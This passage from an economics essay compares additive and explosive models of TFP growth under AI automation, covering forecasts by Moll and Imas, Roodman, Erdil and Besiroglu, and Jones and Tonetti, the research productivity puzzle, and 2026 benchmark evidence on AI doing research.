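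Other forecasters expect much faster growth. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas (2026) consider growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next ten to fifteen years and suggest 4 to 5 percent as a more reasonable baseline for advanced economies. They think the explosion in AI capabilities is already happening, but that the economy will respond with long and variable lags. They contrast their view with those of Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who has said AI could push growth to 10 or 15 percent, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who wrote that growth could reach 30 percent or more in the coming decade.

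The next table shows how large a reset each forecast would require in the additive model if hours of work were constant and capital kept pace, and how long growth would then take to halve if no further break followed. For comparison, the reset of the 1930s was 3.26 percent.

| Forecast | Growth per year | Reset needed, as a share of TFP | Years until growth halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson, US output per hour in the 2020s | 1.8% | 1.3% | about 80 |
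| Moll and Imas, baseline for GDP | 4–5% | 2.8–3.5% | 29–36 |
| Amodei, GDP | 10–15% | 7–10% | 10–14 |
| Aschenbrenner, GDP | 30% or more | 20% or more | 5 or fewer |

The baseline that Moll and Imas present as the sober alternative requires a break about as large as the largest in Philippon's record. His base rate implies less than a one-in-five chance of a break of any size over twenty years. Accepting their baseline therefore means either treating AI as a technology on the scale of electricity or rejecting the additive model. The first position is reasonable, but it has to rest on evidence about AI, because the productivity record can't provide that evidence.

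Many prominent economists now take that possibility seriously. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), whose supporters include sixteen Nobel laureates, warns of an economic transformation larger and vastly faster than the Industrial Revolution. The speed would be the hardest part to achieve. In Philippon's accounting, the 1830 break brought TFP growth of only 0.82 percent a year, no faster than American growth now, and its effects were enormous because they accumulated for a century.

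### Market power

Philippon's best-known work on the American economy concerns competition. In *The Great Reversal* (2019), he argued that a few large firms had come to dominate American markets. According to the Times, he estimated that this cost the average household about $5,000 a year in higher prices. The book came out before the current AI boom, so applying its argument to AI companies is an inference.

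Market power in AI would affect growth most directly through adoption. If a break requires a technology to improve a large share of what the economy already does, its size depends on how many firms use the technology and how well. A few AI companies that charged far more than their costs could slow the technology's spread and make the break smaller or later. They could also keep useful knowledge from other firms. Jones and colleagues cite research by Ufuk Akcigit and Sina Ates, who argue that growing barriers to the spread of knowledge between firms can explain changes in how often American businesses open and close. But the prospect of high profits also helps fund AI research and data centres, so the net effect of market power on the increment is unclear.

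Philippon, Simone Lenzu and Joris Tielens found that a firm's productivity rises linearly with its age. If AI companies followed the same pattern, starting first would not by itself give one company a compounding advantage over the rest. But the finding describes firms in general, and a company that uses its own AI to improve the next version resembles the factory of self-improving robots that Philippon named as an exception.

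## Additive growth compared with models of explosive growth

AI that helps to build better AI would be a case where gains build on themselves. Whether that would make growth explode depends on how past progress and extra research affect new progress. Growth economists usually put both effects in one equation, shown here without the constant that sets the units:

yearly gain in TFP = A^φ R^λ

A is TFP and R is research effort, such as the number of researchers. The exponent φ is positive if existing knowledge makes further gains easier, and negative if the remaining problems are harder. The exponent λ is 1 if doubling research effort doubles the gain, and lower if researchers duplicate each other's work.

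If research effort is constant, φ has the same meaning as in Philippon's regression, where 0 means additive growth and 1 means exponential growth. For values between 0 and 1, TFP eventually grows as a power of time, such as the square of the years elapsed when φ = 0.5. If φ is above 1, growth is hyperbolic. The percentage growth rate rises with the level of TFP, and the equation gives infinite TFP at a finite date. Output can't be infinite, so the model must fail before then, but growth could become extremely fast first.

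If research effort (R) grows, TFP can grow exponentially even when φ is below 1. When R grows by n percent a year, TFP growth settles at λn/(1 − φ) percent. A value for φ is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how R changed.

### World output since 10,000 BCE

Hyperbolic growth has some support in very long-run data. In a 2020 study for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation, David Roodman fitted a model of this kind to estimates of world output. Its core is

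yearly gain in output = sY^(1+B)

where Y is world output and s and B are constants. Roodman adds a term for growth or decay at a fixed rate, and random shocks whose effects carry forward, so that a plague or a lucky century changes everything after it. Points on the fitted curve imply that B is about 0.56, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by nearly half.

The data start with output of $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE (4 million people living on $400 a year each, in 1990 dollars) and end at $73.6 trillion in 2019. When Roodman runs the model forward from 2019, the median date of infinite output is 2047, give or take 16 years. In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a similar curve to world population and projected that it would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026, but population growth peaked in 1968 and has since halved.

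Roodman tested the model by fitting it to the data before each date and simulating the next step. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of the simulations, so output grew faster in the nineteenth century than the earlier pattern implied. All four observations since 1990 were low relative to the simulations. On the fitted curve, growth should have reached about 6.4 percent a year by 2019, but world output only doubled between 2000 and 2019, or about 3.7 percent a year. The curve implies growth of about 8.5 percent a year by 2026.

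The usual explanation for the long acceleration is a loop between people and ideas. More people had more ideas, and ideas such as better farming fed more people. The loop weakened when richer families began having fewer children, which explains the recent shortfall reasonably well. AI matters to the argument because a richer economy can build more computers even if it doesn't raise more children.

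The breaks that Philippon dates to 1650, 1830 and 1930 are another way to interpret the same acceleration. Unlike the smooth curve, they fit both the sudden speed-up of the nineteenth century and the steady American increments since the 1930s. But they don't explain why later breaks were larger. Under his rule, growth in the very long run is only exponential, so to reproduce twelve thousand years of acceleration, breaks would have to become more frequent or larger relative to TFP as the economy grew.

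The two readings describe different quantities, so neither easily refutes the other. Until about 1800 most people lived near subsistence, so estimates of world output before then are mostly estimates of population. Those estimates can show that population growth accelerated, but not how TFP grew.

### Direct replies to Philippon

AI forecasters have published few direct replies to Philippon. The most detailed one known is *Report likelihood ratios*, a 2022 post on the forum LessWrong that compares how probable the observed data are under linear and exponential models. American TFP data since 1954 were about 50 times as probable under the linear model, but only 1.56 times as probable once both models allowed volatility to decline over time. The result reversed for Philippon's proxy for British productivity, which goes back to the 1200s. Those data were 3,742 times as probable under the exponential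 model when both models had breaks at his three dates.

The post warns against taking that last number literally, since a coding mistake or a failed search for the best fit is more likely than odds of thousands to one. In *Discussion on Thomas Philippon's paper on TFP growth being linear* (2022), a short forum thread, Lukas Finnveden called the critique excellent and concluded that the paper shouldn't change anyone's view of exponential growth much.

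The volatility objection is now weaker for the United States, because the additive model still outperformed the exponential one when Jones and colleagues let volatility change in both. Their tests don't cover years before 1890, so they don't affect the British evidence against a piecewise linear history. But an exponential model that needs new growth rates at several dates doesn't help much in predicting the next century's growth either.

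### Why more research has not produced larger gains

In rich countries, research effort has grown enormously since the Second World War, while the American TFP increment has stayed roughly flat. Economists call this the research productivity puzzle. If φ were 0 and λ were 1, research growing by 4 percent a year would make the increment grow by 4 percent a year instead of staying roughly flat.

The increment stays flat while A and R both rise only if their effects cancel, which requires φ × (growth of TFP) + λ × (growth of R) = 0. If research effort grows by 4 percent a year, TFP grows by 1.3 percent, and λ is 1, then φ is −4/1.3, or about −3. Doubling TFP would then cut the gain from a given amount of research to one-eighth.

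Published estimates of φ are often nearer −2. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) takes that value from earlier work by Nicholas Bloom and co-authors. (Jones here is Charles Jones of Stanford, not Philippon's co-author Callum Jones.) Much of the gap depends on whether growth is assumed to be constant in increments or in percentage terms. With the same illustrative figures, constant percentage growth gives 1 − φ = 4/1.3, so φ is about −2.

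Both values are far from the near-zero φ that Jones and colleagues infer from the path of TFP alone. Their value describes that path correctly, but it equals the φ in the equation above only if research effort was constant or didn't matter.

They reply that formal research spending covers only a fraction of innovative activity and that data from before the Second World War are mostly missing, so true research effort may have grown much more slowly than measured effort. They add that estimates of φ based on research spending are unstable. Both points are fair, but Jones and colleagues concede that the additive model "does not solve the research productivity puzzle", which they treat as a separate question about how research produces ideas.

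Alexey Guzey and co-authors made a different objection in 2021. As Jones and colleagues summarise it, the finding that ideas are getting harder to find depends on the choice of productivity measure, and many series, including American TFP, don't look exponential. Bloom's measure divides percentage growth by the number of researchers, so under additive growth it falls even when that number is constant. With the figures above, research productivity falls by about 5.3 percent a year on Bloom's measure and by 4 percent using absolute increments, so Guzey's objection accounts for about a quarter of the decline.

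The patent evidence from Fort and colleagues suggests that harder research problems may not fully explain slower growth. If research still produces patents as easily as before but everything else contributes less to growth, AI could greatly increase the number of inventions but raise TFP by much less.

### If output can buy research

Companies already pay for research out of their revenue, but much of the money goes to researchers, whose wages rise with productivity. Companies that spend a fixed share of output on research therefore hire a roughly fixed share of the workforce. The cost of AI systems that do research need not rise with wages, so a richer economy could buy proportionally more research.

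Suppose R is proportional to output. With a constant human workforce and enough time for firms to add capital, output is proportional to A^(1/(1−α)). Substituting this into the equation gives

yearly gain in TFP ∝ A^(φ + λ/(1−α))

Growth is hyperbolic if the new exponent is above 1. With α = 0.3 and λ = 1, the exponent is about 1.4 for φ = 0, so additive growth would become explosive. For φ = −3, the exponent is about −1.6, and even the absolute gains would shrink as TFP rose.

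The hyperbolic case is hard to reconcile with the research puzzle. If λ is 1, φ must be above −0.43 for the exponent to exceed 1. Flat increments and TFP growth of 1.3 percent then imply that true research effort grew by less than about 0.6 percent a year. Lowering λ doesn't help, because if research effort really grew by 4 percent a year, every positive λ that fits the flat increments makes the exponent negative. Anyone who expects automated research alone to cause explosive growth therefore has to believe that the research statistics are badly wrong.

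### If AI also replaces workers

AI could instead replace labour in production. The labour term in the production function then becomes another kind of capital, and output takes the form Y = AK, with A rescaled to reflect the cost of AI workers. If the economy saves a share s of output and a share δ of its capital wears out each year, capital grows at the rate sA − δ. A keeps rising under additive growth, so this rate rises too. Output therefore grows faster than exponentially, but it doesn't reach infinity at a finite date.

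Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, estimate how fast such an economy might grow. They assume that hardware able to do one average worker's job costs about $15,000, based on a rough estimate of the human brain's computing power. With a saving rate of 20 percent and no technological progress, output grows by about 30 percent a year before depreciation. If the brain's computing power is ten times their estimate, their formula gives growth of only about 6 percent. Investment delays of about three years would reduce the 30 percent growth rate to somewhat under 20 percent.

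Almost none of this growth comes from rising TFP. At today's additive pace, a year's TFP gain would raise the growth rate from 30 percent to about 30.25 percent. Growth is this fast because workers can be copied, so it wouldn't need the huge TFP resets that fast forecasts require when hours of work are constant. However, Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge that doubling the workforce while the number of human consumers stays the same differs from doubling the population. Each person would have to consume far more, or better, goods and services, which may be difficult without new technology.

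Their strongest argument combines the two feedbacks. In the notation used here, they find that growth is hyperbolic if

λ/(1 − φ) + d > 1

where d measures returns to scale on the inputs that output can buy. If d is 1, doubling all these inputs doubles output. When AI does only research, the purchasable input in production is ordinary capital, so d equals α and the condition is the same as the one derived above. When AI replaces workers too, d rises to about 1, and any positive return to research is then enough.

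| Assumption, with λ = 1 | AI replaces researchers only: λ/(1 − φ) + 0.3 | AI replaces researchers and other workers: λ/(1 − φ) + 1 |
|---|---|---|
| φ = 0 | 1.30, hyperbolic | 2.00, hyperbolic |
| φ = −2 | 0.63, not hyperbolic | 1.33, hyperbolic |
| φ = −3 | 0.55, not hyperbolic | 1.25, hyperbolic |

The additive record therefore can't rule out explosive growth after full automation. In this model, explosive growth can happen even if ideas get harder to find very quickly. Erdil and Besiroglu think explosive growth this century is about as likely as not if AI can do most or all economic tasks, and they consider probabilities below 20 percent unreasonably low. They give some weight to limits from regulation and scarce inputs such as land and energy, but their estimate depends mostly on the assumption that AI can substitute for people almost everywhere.

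### Bottlenecks

Jones and Tonetti model what happens while people are still needed for some tasks. They treat tasks as complements, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, so abundant output from one task can't easily make up for too little of another. At that value, total output would stay finite even if a third of the economy produced unlimited output.

Jones and Tonetti attribute much of past growth to automation. They estimate that machines' productivity at the tasks they perform has risen at least 5 percentage points a year faster than people's. By their estimate, if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, essentially all TFP growth since then would have disappeared. This result depends on ChatGPT's estimates of the share of tasks machines performed in each period, which Jones and Tonetti identify as the paper's weak point. If the true automation rate was half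 as high, at least 45 percent of TFP growth would still have disappeared.

They then simulate the future with λ = 1 and φ = −2. Growth eventually explodes in their baseline, although those values would rule that out in the simpler equation for automated research. It explodes because a 1 percent increase in the stock of ideas raises machine productivity by more than 6 percent in their model, and better machines then take over more tasks. The overall strength of this feedback is 1.40, and any value above 1 leads to explosive growth.

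But the explosion is very slow. Starting from growth of 1.4 percent a year, a simple equation with that feedback takes 178 years to reach infinity. In the full simulation, output per person is only 4 percent above its old trend by 2040 and 19 percent above by 2060. If AI also makes research 25 percent more productive, the 2040 gain rises to 22 percent. Jones and Tonetti call the January 2026 version very preliminary and expect its numbers to change.

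Over the next few decades, this baseline would be hard to distinguish from additive growth. Output per person rises by about 37 percent in the baseline's first twenty years, while output per hour rises by about 25 percent over a similar period in the additive model without a break. The growth rate rises over time in the baseline and falls in the additive model, but ordinary noise could hide much of the difference for years.

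Erdil and Besiroglu also allow for bottlenecks, but get much larger gains from the same elasticity. If AI automates 90 percent of tasks and makes their output almost free, they find that total output could rise a hundredfold, compared with tenfold under the static formula in Jones and Tonetti. Erdil and Besiroglu get the larger figure because they move the freed workers and capital into the remaining tasks, while Jones and Tonetti hold those tasks' output fixed in this calculation. If AI automates all cognitive work, which Jones and Tonetti put at a third of GDP, the gain is 50 percent without reallocation and 125 percent with it. Some reallocation seems likely over a decade or more, so the smaller figures are probably too low for the long run.

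Even a 50 percent gain would add about 4 percentage points to annual growth if it arrived within ten years. The disagreement is therefore as much about the speed of automation as about bottlenecks. Jones and Tonetti base their pace of automation on seventy years of history. That pace is reasonable if AI continues earlier automation, but much too slow if AI can learn most remaining tasks within a few years.

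### Evidence from AI research in 2026

AI systems have begun to match experts at parts of AI research. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested how well models choose experiments and interpret the results. On eight open-ended tasks, each model proposed experiments, and the same coding agent ran them on a single chip for up to 40 hours. Jaffe and Sherburn compared the models with the best human attempt at each task, from a pool of 24 experts who worked under the same limits. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time (95 percent interval 1.15 to 4.37) and cost about one-thirtieth as much per run.

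That efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of the final results, compared with the experts', has doubled only every 14.6 months and shows no acceleration. Jaffe and Sherburn also chose tasks with quick feedback and easily checked answers. When they put the faster trend into an existing forecasting model, its median date for superintelligent AI moved from mid-2030 to late 2028, but they call the substitution naive.

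The feedback from output to research requires cheap AI researchers, and the experiment shows them in one field, computing, where Philippon finds exponential growth most plausible. Drug trials, construction and hospital care are limited much more by physical tests and slow adoption, so the result is weak evidence about research effort across the economy.

Suppose AI nonetheless raised effective research effort tenfold everywhere, and effort then stayed at that level. With φ = −3 and λ = 1, TFP would rise by about 44 percent in the first decade and 15 percent in the second. The first decade would look like a break somewhat larger than that of the 1930s. But the absolute gains would then shrink, whereas after one of Philippon's breaks only the percentage growth rate falls. Research effort would have to keep growing very quickly to sustain the first decade's pace.

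Even prominent advocates of the explosive growth argument don't necessarily expect full automation soon. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Erdil and Besiroglu discussed why artificial general intelligence might take another three decades. In a later debate, which Patel published on 27 November 2026, Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation. He gave about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.
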